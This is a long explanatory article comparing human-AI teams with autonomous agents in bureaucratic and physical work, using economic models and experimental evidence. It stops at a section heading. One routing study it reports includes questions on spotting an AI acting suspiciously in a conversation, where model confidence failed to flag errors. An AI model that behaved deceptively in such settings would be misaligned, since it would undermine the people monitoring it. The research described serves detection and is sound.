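# Human-AI Teams versus Autonomous AI Agents in Institutions and Physical Work

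## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

A centaur team is one or more people working with AI on a task, where a person makes the decisions or can change them. An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving or correcting it. Economists, AI researchers and commentators disagree about which will do better work as AI improves. Some expect teams to keep their advantage longest in jobs that depend on institutions, such as obtaining a building permit, or on the physical world, such as fitting a drain. Others think the person will soon hinder the work in these jobs too.

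The term "centaur" comes from computer-assisted chess, in which a human player consults a program before choosing a move. Players took the name from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Many writers on AI use "cyborg" instead, with much the same meaning.

### Where a team ends and an agent begins

Most real arrangements fall between human-AI teams and fully autonomous agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the AI for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent does the planning. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot pass, such as a login screen, or an action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press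 an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from capability, so a very able agent has little autonomy if its developers make it ask before every action.

Only the observer's agent is autonomous in the strict sense. The approver's role is harder to classify. Suppose an agent researches, writes and files a licence application, and a person types in a password and clicks "confirm". The person could have refused, so this is a team, but the AI did everything that took skill. If the pair succeeds where the same agent fails unattended, the result shows that someone had to hold the password, but not that the person knew anything the AI didn't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so a comparison of "the AI" with "the team" may compare two amounts of human involvement.

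The definition of a centaur team also excludes AI-directed human labour, where the AI decides what happens and people carry it out with no power to change the plan. Successes from such arrangements don't count in favour of centaur teams.

### Krier's reasons for expecting teams to last

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind sets out the optimistic case in his essay "The Cyborg Era". He doesn't expect one agent to suddenly become able to do everything a person does, because AI capabilities arrive at different speeds and reach different levels. People can fill the gaps while they last. He compares AI with immigration and globalisation, which also brought new pools of intelligence into economies at an uneven pace.

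He also thinks forecasters focus too much on digital tasks. Work with robots and materials moves at its own pace, and a slow physical step can hold up a project even if AI finished the paperwork in minutes. A capable model also has to be adapted to local needs, conditions and law before it becomes a useful product. Finally, Krier cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr to argue that somebody has to organise intelligence before it produces anything of value.

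That last reason fits Krier's general view of AI. In a post reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he rejects the idea that AI is a single entity and likens it to a stock market or the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly write in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents rather than one mind, and that people will have to learn to orchestrate and govern them.

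Some of these reasons support a role for people better than others. Uneven progress and physical bottlenecks point to things that AI cannot yet do. Someone still has to fit products to local law and organise many workers, but Krier gives no reason why it must be a human. An AI that can write accounting software may also be able to adapt it to French tax rules, and one agent can already assign work to others. So these last two needs are mainly reasons to expect AI to take longer to replace people.

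Krier sets demanding conditions for the end of the period: a person would have to add negative value, computing power would have to be highly abundant, bottlenecks would have to disappear, and demand for human-made things would have to fall to zero. The condition about demand is too strict if the question is who does better work, because audiences may go on paying to hear human singers long after AI does the theatre's accounts better without human help. People are also slow and expensive, so a firm might reasonably drop the person from a task well before every bottleneck has disappeared.

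### Bureaucratic and physical work

An environment is bureaucratic to the extent that progress depends on permission from people who check who is asking and whose criteria are partly unwritten. Opening a café, for example, involves plenty of bureaucracy as well as physical work. The bank checks the owner's identity before it opens an account, the landlord needs a signature on the lease, and the local authority may require a permit for tables on the pavement. A hygiene inspector has discretion, and might respond to the same cracked tile with a warning or by delaying the opening for a month. Some rules are unwritten, such as that it helps to ring the inspector before the builders start.

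Meanwhile, someone has to carry in the espresso machine, connect it to a drain that isn't where the plan shows it, and taste the coffee. Milk spoils, and mistakes are harder to undo than in software. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, but a builder who has tiled over a leaking pipe has to break the tiles to fix it. The owner also can't rehearse the opening many times and keep the best attempt.

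The café example also shows three separate reasons for keeping a person involved, which arguments about AI and work often treat as one. The AI may lack a skill, such as telling which of the inspector's remarks is serious. It lacks a body, so it cannot lift the machine. It also lacks legal standing, so it cannot sign the lease. Signing is a reserved step, meaning that the law or an organisation's rules allow only a person to take it. Better models can close the gap in skill and better robots the gap in physical ability, but even an AI that managed the café better than a person in every respect would still need someone to sign the lease.

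### Three versions of the claim

The modest version of the claim is that human-AI teams outperform autonomous AI agents today. *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job* quotes David Oks, who argues that whether AI can do each task a person does matters much less than whether adding a person anywhere in the process can still improve the output. He thinks a person can still improve it, even in software engineering, partly because someone has to tell the coding agent what they or their company prefer.

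A test should give the autonomous agent the same written brief as the human-AI team, and credit the person only with what they add afterwards. Every agent gets its goal from somebody, so if stating the goal were enough to make a team, there would be no autonomous agents to compare with, and the claim would be true by definition.

Krier makes a bolder claim, that teams will continue to outperform autonomous AI for a "long time", by which he means roughly ten to twenty years. Others expect a much shorter period. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, thinks superhuman AI could arrive by the end of 2027 and leave almost everyone unemployable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026). Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives no end date. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he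 looks forward to a human and AI "co-superintelligence".

The economist Ben Jones argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that people will always have something to add. He draws on the history of innovation to claim that automation never takes over all work and keeps creating bottlenecks that only people can solve. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming an AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, as computing power grows, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, and people keep at most some supplementary work. The two economists differ mainly over the assumption that AI can do all this work. Past machines always left some work they couldn't do, so the history of automation is weak evidence about an AI that could do all of it.

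Claims about jobs are separate from all of these versions, though the debates overlap. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues only that it's possible that people will always have plentiful, well-paid work, which could be true even if AI did each task better alone. *Why I'm worried about job loss* accepts Oks's point that people with AI often outperform AI alone today, but points out that this doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are distributed. For example, one person supervising a thousand agents might make an unbeatable team that doesn't need that person's former colleagues.

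The versions of the claim also need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can show whether human-AI teams or autonomous agents perform better today. For the next decade or two, the best available guide is a trend, especially whether the person's contribution shrinks as models improve. No experiment could establish the "always" version, which has to rest on economic theory or on rules that people choose to keep.

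### A fair test

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, object that AI benchmarks usually leave people out, and propose "centaur evaluations" in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both work, writes performance on a task, Y, as a production function, Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0), and the team scores f(K, L). The derivative ∂f/∂L gives the value of one more minute of human time.

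Performance has to include more than accuracy. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the quality of the result, the time and resources it took, and how stable performance is across conditions, along with effects on the person such as learning and mental effort. Quality, cost and time matter most when choosing between a team and an agent. A team that prepares a slightly more accurate permit application than an agent but files it three weeks later may be the worse choice.

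Kulveit and colleagues frame their central question as how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. That comparison measures augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the team must also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Comparing only the people and the team would suggest a success, because the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points. But the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In identifying birds, the team achieved synergy, scoring 90% against 81% for people alone and 73% for the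 AI alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the definition into symbols. Let X be the truth, H the person's judgement, A the AI's judgement and F the final decision. Synergy requires both

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

The left-hand inequality alone is augmentation of the person. The right-hand one is the one that matters for the dispute over autonomous agents, and a little arithmetic shows what it demands. Cases that both the AI and the team get right cancel out, which leaves

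Pr(F = X) − Pr(A = X) = Pr(team right, AI wrong) − Pr(team wrong, AI right).

The team outperforms the AI alone only if it corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong. In the hotel reviews, the team spoiled four more answers per hundred than it corrected. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people reject correct recommendations they don't understand, or intervene in tasks that the AI already does better. Outperforming the AI also gets harder as models improve. When the AI is right 99% of the time, people can correct at most one answer in a hundred and could spoil the other ninety-nine.

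Augmentation still matters where full automation is ruled out, which Vaccaro and colleagues note can happen for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In those settings, the practical choice is between a person with AI and a person without it. But reserving a step for a person can also let the team beat the AI alone even if the person contributes nothing else. If only a person may sign the lease, the AI alone scores zero on "open a café", however well it does everything else. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring the person's contribution by running the agent with no help, then adding human involvement one level at a time until the agent passes a set threshold. If approval alone is enough, the agent probably lacked permission. If it needs advice, it lacked knowledge or judgement.

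The choice of tasks can determine a study's result in advance. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 45 people and five language models on programming problems designed to require collaboration. They kept a problem template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and each leading model at most 10%. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone 18.89% and teams 31.11%. The 12-point gap between teams and unaided people is informative, but the near-zero score for AI alone mostly reflects the selection and is little evidence of how often such problems come up in ordinary programming.

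Testers also have to decide what counts as "alone". Kulveit and colleagues point to driverless cars, which share the road with human drivers while operators monitor the fleet. Testers who look only inside the car would count no people and miss the several in the control room, whose wages belong in the cost.

### Three periods and a thousand dollars

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed dividing the history of a field into a human period, a cyborg period and an AI period to describe how the balance between humans and AI changes over time. A commenter on their proposal suggested a test, which is to ask how much of a $1,000 project budget is best spent on people.

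| Period | Who does best | Best use of $1,000 | Examples from the original discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People clearly outperform AI, which may help a little | All of it on people | Sculpture, some areas of research |
| Cyborg | Teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone | A split between people and AI | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | AI does as well or better without people | All of it on AI | Chess, go, shogi |

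Each field has its own timetable. Kulveit and Hadshar acknowledge that some fields may never reach an AI period, and that others may pass through the cyborg period quickly or skip it. A single café could be in all three periods at once, with software keeping the books unaided while a plumber works without software.

The budget test is stricter than the test for synergy, because money not spent on a person can buy more computing. For example, an agent with $200 of computing might score 80 out of 100, and adding an expert for $800 might raise the score to 90. The team shows synergy if the expert alone scores below 90. But if the agent alone would score 93 with $1,000 of computing, the team fails the budget test. With human time L at price w and computing K at price p, the best split of the budget is where the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of output: (∂f/∂L)/w = (∂f/∂K)/p. The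 AI period begins when even the first dollar spent on a person adds less than another dollar of computing would.

The test needs two refinements to avoid silly results. First, the split in a cyborg period may be very lopsided, as in AI research, where laboratories spend enormous sums on computing and still need researchers. Second, neither share should fall to zero if its price changes tenfold, which excludes cases where people remain only because they are cheap.

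Adding a person to an AI system is guaranteed to do no harm only if the system can recognise bad advice and ignore it. If the person's judgement is worse than the AI's in 999 cases out of 1,000, and nothing identifies the exception, the best policy is to ignore the person every time and save the cost of hiring them.

The commenter did not say how to count people who only say what they want and whether they like the result. Even a well-aligned AI needs someone to do this. Counting it as labour would extend the cyborg period indefinitely, and every satisfied customer would count as a member of the team.

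## Why would a person add value to a more capable AI?

A person can add value to an AI that does most things better than they do if the work needs something the AI cannot supply, or if the AI makes mistakes that the person notices. Economists have modelled the first case in several ways. Simple probability is enough to analyse the second case and to work out when a person starts to do harm.

### When one input runs short

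A bottleneck task limits total output however much of everything else there is. Coey (2026) uses the simplest possible formula for this:

Y = min(A, B)

Here Y is output, A is the work that AI can do and B is the work that only people can do. Suppose an agent can draft 50 permit applications a week, and an architect can settle the open questions with the planning office for five of them. The firm gets min(50, 5) = 5 permits. Without the architect, B would be zero and the firm would get no permits. If the agent drafted 500 applications, the firm would still get only five permits, but it would get a sixth if the architect had time for one more application.

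Coey thinks B is largely the taste to know what to produce, along with the trustworthiness, moral authority and communication skills that get people in an organisation to work toward the same goal. When A costs almost nothing and B stays scarce, he expects a lot of slop, meaning fluent products that serve no good purpose.

The formula favours the person because it assumes the AI can do none of B. A person who is merely better at B may add nothing. If one copy of the agent could settle even one application a week with the planning office, the firm could run 50 copies and get all 50 permits. Adding the architect would still give min(50, 55) = 50.

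### When every step has to go right

In many jobs, one bad step ruins all the good ones. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model represents this by multiplying the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. Kremer named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who has a fixed amount of time and can hand some tasks to a machine.

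The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the algebra. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each and reaches a quality of a·h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is (a·h/n)ⁿ. If a machine of quality θ takes over k of the tasks, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each remaining one, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a·h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

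Suppose a worker has ten hours, five tasks and a productivity of 1. With two hours each, every task reaches quality 2, and output is the product of the five qualities, 2⁵ = 32. If a machine of quality 1.5 takes over three tasks, the worker can spend five hours on each of the other two. Output rises to 1.5³ × 5² ≈ 84, even though the machine does its three tasks worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If the machine did all five tasks, output would be only 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6.

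The worker adds value even to a machine of quality 5, which is far better than the worker originally was at every task. Alone, the machine produces 5⁵ = 3,125. If it does four tasks and the worker spends all ten hours on the fifth, output is 5⁴ × 10 = 6,250. The machine alone outperforms the team only once its quality passes 10, the level the worker reaches by spending all ten hours on one task.

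The team's advantage depends heavily on quality rising in proportion to time. Negotiating a lease for ten hours instead of two may get better terms, but taking longer to sign it won't. If the worker's quality on the last task levels off at 4, the team produces 2,500, which is less than the machine produces alone. The model also holds the machine's quality fixed, while a real agent can often do better with more computing, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best.

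### Weak links in a whole economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to economic growth. He points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, without making anyone 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

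Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a softer formula than the minimum:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Ten units of each task give an output of 5. Raising the first task to 100 units gives 9.1, and an infinite amount of it gives 10. Better AI on the first task therefore raises output by less and less until the other task also improves.

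Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, since weak links soon limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks. The estimate is rough, because they identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

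These results explain why very capable AI might raise total output slowly, but they are weaker evidence about how long people will remain the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, when companies have strong reason to focus it on the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. Finally, he objects that Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, which leaves out the possibility of a person and an AI doing a bottleneck task together as a centaur team.

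### Having a job without improving the result

Comparative advantage is a different argument, and it applies even if AI does everything better. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than another worker would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. It makes sense to have the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient, for a total of $2,200.

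The patient, however, gets a $200 appointment when a $1,000 one was technically possible. The human doctor has a job because computing is scarce, and the AI would still do better in an experiment comparing the two. Comparative advantage can therefore keep many people in work even if no human-AI team outperforms AI alone.

The argument holds only if the AI's lead varies between tasks. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that gains from trade remain unless robots are better than people at everything by the same proportion. The argument also requires people and AI to face different limits, which Econlib identifies as time for people and computing for AI.

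Working with a person also has drawbacks that Smith's example leaves out. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* argues that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. In Smith's example, if briefing the human doctor and checking the notes took a tenth of the AI's hour, $200 of engineering would be lost, which is as much as the doctor produced. If they took longer, using the doctor would be a net loss. The essay adds that people may waste valuable inputs. For example, a hospital would hesitate to give a patient to a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. A reader replied that AI would be too expensive for most of these jobs because it would have more valuable work to do. That is plausible for a haircut, where a poor result is easy to fix, but less so for surgery.

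Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not reserve essential work for people forever. If AI specialised in some of the tasks that growth requires and people in the rest, AI's output would keep rising as computing grew, while people's output stayed fixed. Eventually, another unit of computing would be worth more in the people's tasks than in AI's own. In his model, output from essential work ends up proportional to the total of computing and human labour, with each person counted as the amount of computing their work saves. Hiring someone would then help in the same way as adding a few chips to a data centre, without contributing anything the AI lacks.

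### A permit in twenty steps

A person can still have a role when the AI has every skill the job needs, because the AI can make mistakes. For example, a permit application might have 20 steps, and an error in any of them would lead to rejection. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with errors independent of each other, completes the application without error with probability

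0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Now a person reviews every step. The reviewer catches and corrects 80% of the errors, but also changes 0.2% of the correct steps into wrong ones. The chance that a step ends up right is

0.98 × 0.998 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.99404,

and the whole application succeeds with probability 0.99404²⁰ ≈ 0.89. The reviewer has saved about 22 applications in every hundred.

A better agent gets 99.9% of steps right and succeeds alone with probability 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98. With the same reviewer, each step ends up right with probability

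0.999 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.997802,

so the application succeeds with probability 0.997802²⁰ ≈ 0.96. The reviewer is as careful as before but now has few errors to catch and almost 20 correct steps to spoil. Even if the agent were perfect, this reviewer would ruin about 4% of the applications.

More generally, let e be the agent's error rate per step, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s the share of correct steps the reviewer spoils. Review improves the result only if c × e > s × (1 − e), which rearranges to

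e > s/(c + s).

For this reviewer the threshold is 0.002/0.802, or about 0.25%. Once the agent gets more than 99.75% of steps right, the reviewer lowers the success rate. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors lowers it once the agent gets more than about 99% right. In the hotel-review experiment, people did make the AI less accurate.

The value of review depends greatly on which steps the reviewer checks. Suppose all the better agent's errors fall in two difficult steps, each with a 1% error rate, while the other 18 are always right. The agent alone still succeeds 98% of the time. Checking only the two difficult steps raises success to 99%, but checking all 20 lowers it to 96%. A person can therefore help a very accurate agent if someone can tell in advance which steps are doubtful.

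A reviewer should catch a larger share of errors when they know something the agent doesn't, such as how a particular inspector interprets the rules. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that AI predictions improved medical diagnoses only when experts could combine them with information about the context. But a reviewer who never prepares applications may gradually get worse at spotting bad ones, because expertise needs practice. *Workflows and Automation* models work in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do.

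An organisation can also check only the finished application instead of every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI run through several steps, has a person check the final output, and repeats the whole run if the output fails. The expected human time is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. The 98% agent would need 1.5 checks on average, and the 99.9% agent barely more than one.

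In one of their examples, the AI succeeds at the second of three steps only 30% of the time, and giving that step to a person would take less human time. Yet the plan that takes the least human time overall gives all three steps to the AI. It takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step is assigned separately to whichever of the two requires less human time, because one check at the end replaces the human work in between. Being better than the AI at a step is therefore not always enough reason to give it to a person. The calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a failed run. With a permit application, the checker may not discover that the agent forgot to notify a neighbour until the application is rejected.

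### What review costs

A reviewer can raise the success rate and still not be worth having. Let V be the value of a successful application, w the reviewer's hourly wage, t the hours of review, D the days of delay and d the cost of each day. Review pays if

V × (success rate with review − success rate without) > w × t + d × D.

Suppose, for illustration, that a permit is worth $10,000 to a café owner and an error would lose all of that value. Review takes four hours at $60 an hour, and the reviewer's backlog delays the opening by three days at $300 a day. Review therefore costs a total of $240 + $900 = $1,140.

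| Agent's accuracy per step | Success, agent alone | Success, with review | Value of the change in success | Net of wage and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 89% | +$2,200 | +$1,060 |
| 99% | 82% | 92% | +$1,050 | −$90 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 94% | +$370 | −$770 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | −$230 | −$1,370 |

Human review makes the owner better off until the agent gets about 98.9% of steps right. Between 98.9% and 99.75%, review still raises the success rate, but the owner is better off without it. Above 99.75%, review lowers the success rate.

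Delay makes up most of the cost here, and it matters more as the agent gets faster. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, describes why. If a fraction f of the total time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The part that stays slow sets the limit. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives the example of an engineering process that spends 20% of its time generating designs. A generator that works 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by only 1.235 times, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25 times. Similarly, if a permit used to need 17 days of drafting and three days of review, an instant draft makes the process at most 6.7 times faster. Review used to take 15% of the time and now takes nearly all of it.

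Software companies already have this problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that, in Faros AI's data from more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, while review time rose by 91%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to the human judgement that new problems require, and concludes that adding agents doesn't make this judgement faster. Removing the person wouldn't remove every bottleneck, though. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams made up only of AI agents also stayed within the limits of Amdahl's law, and gained almost nothing from extra members when each step depended on the one before.

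Delay costs nothing if the work would have had to wait anyway. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If the café's builders need another three weeks regardless, a three-day review of the permit doesn't postpone the opening. The only cost of review is then the reviewer's $240, so review is worthwhile until the agent is right on about 99.6% of steps. Slow physical work can therefore make a reviewer worth keeping for longer, even if the reviewer has nothing to do with the building work.

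### Which bottlenecks last

The models that make a person valuable also make replacing that person valuable. Coey gives the example of someone who splits their time equally between programming and communication. Halving the communication time raises output by a third, but if AI has already reduced the programming time to zero, it doubles output. Companies will spend the most on removing whichever bottleneck is left, and Coey expects the bottlenecks to disappear one by one until human-AI teams have no advantage.

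Wages add to this incentive. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million on automating a task. A firm whose worker has 19 other tasks must still pay that worker, while a firm that automates a worker's last task saves the whole salary. One reader of the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly stopped being valuable. The focus mechanism reduces the incentive, because the worker has the whole day for the last task and so does it best.

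Whether AI can learn B depends on what B is. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain that older software could only follow rules that a programmer had written down. This protected work that people know how to do but cannot fully describe, such as making a persuasive argument. Modern AI can learn such skills from examples, so this work is no longer much protected. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models tasks that complement each other and finds that automation keeps increasing until machines do all production. An inspector's unwritten preferences should be learnable if there are records of thousands of past decisions, but they will be harder to learn if the inspector explains them only over the phone.

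Restrepo expects even the human touch to become mostly a question of cost. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best therapists and was always available. He thinks people might keep some supplementary work, which could include crafts, hospitality and judicial work. On that view, the café waiter's job might outlast the architect's because the economy can grow without more waiters.

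Autor and Thompson add that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over first. Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult problems. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the difficult tracking and pricing, which left mainly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and employment grew by 175%. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise required was associated with 18% higher wages.

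The same difference affects what a person can add to an AI. If the agent drafts the permit application and leaves the dispute over fire exits to an architect, the architect's expertise may well improve the result. If it also handles the dispute and leaves someone only to deliver the plans, employment may hold up, but that person no longer improves any decisions. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the part of a job left after automation can become more valuable or just smaller. Autor and Thompson expect collaboration to last where there is little incentive to improve the AI or where matching human performance is too expensive. In other cases, they think it may be only a "brief waystation" before full automation.

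If a rule reserves a step for a person, such as signing a lease, that step remains a bottleneck as long as the rule exists. The rule may not be permanent, though, because the more time and money a required signature takes, the more companies stand to gain from lobbying to change it.

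## Do human-AI teams beat AI alone in experiments?

People usually do better with AI than without it. But when the AI is better at the task than the person, the team usually does worse than the AI alone. The best-known evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures, which gave 370 comparisons.

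The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, teams outperformed people alone by 0.64, which is called augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

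The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. For example, a person can think of a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

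The last two rows matter most for the future of centaur teams, because when AI overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost. But this pattern comes from comparing different tasks, and might not hold for a single task as AI gets better at it.

Most of the AI in those experiments is now obsolete. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that teams have got worse. Only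 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone. The rest can show whether people do better with AI, but not whether a team does better than AI alone.

### Knowing when to defer

In the hotel-review experiment, the team scored four points below the AI alone. It could have matched the AI by accepting every answer, so people must have overruled some correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it has made a mistake. The bird experiment, where the team beat both people alone and the AI alone, fits this explanation. People were better than the AI at identifying birds and seem to have known when to ignore it.

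Over-reliance means accepting the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. A team that accepts every answer scores the same as the AI, so over-reliance can stop a team from beating the AI, but only under-reliance can make it do worse. If the AI is more accurate than the people working with it, warning them not to trust it may therefore make the team less accurate.

Experts under-rely on AI too. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Seeing the output helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, but made results worse when the AI's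 confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and doctors should read the rest.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Under that proposal, the person no longer chooses when to defer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this kind of routing on questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception. They compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

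The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Xu and colleagues took its most common answer and the average confidence of the responses that gave it. They used 40% of the questions to correct the stated confidence, so that answers marked as 70% certain would be right about 70% of the time, and used the same questions to find the best cut-off. The system used the AI's answer if its corrected confidence reached the cut-off, and people's answer otherwise. Stricter versions, which did best, also considered people's confidence.

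On the remaining 952 questions, the AI alone scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the people scored 49.9%. The best routing scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions. When the system used individual answers instead of majority votes, the gain was 0.3 points. The study was far too small to distinguish gains of this size from chance.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so a perfect system for choosing between their answers could in principle have raised the score to about 78%. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the 122 test questions where it was least sure, the AI scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%. Questions that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers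 from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers to the doubtful questions, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's score to 38.3%, just above the AI's own. Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

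Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people only the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised scores by 25 points on long reading passages but lowered them by 42 points on graduate-level science. It did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so people were never asked whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

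Routing worked better in an earlier study of fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about 3% over AI alone from sending low-confidence claims to people. The paper attributes the gain to human ratings that were more accurate than the AI's. Showing the raters all of the AI assistant's output, including its reasoning, ratings and confidence, made the results worse.

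The participants in the study by Xu and colleagues were not specialists, which put them at a disadvantage on graduate-level science. Experts might correct more of the AI's mistakes, but a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would leave them fewer to correct.

### Trials in medicine and forecasting

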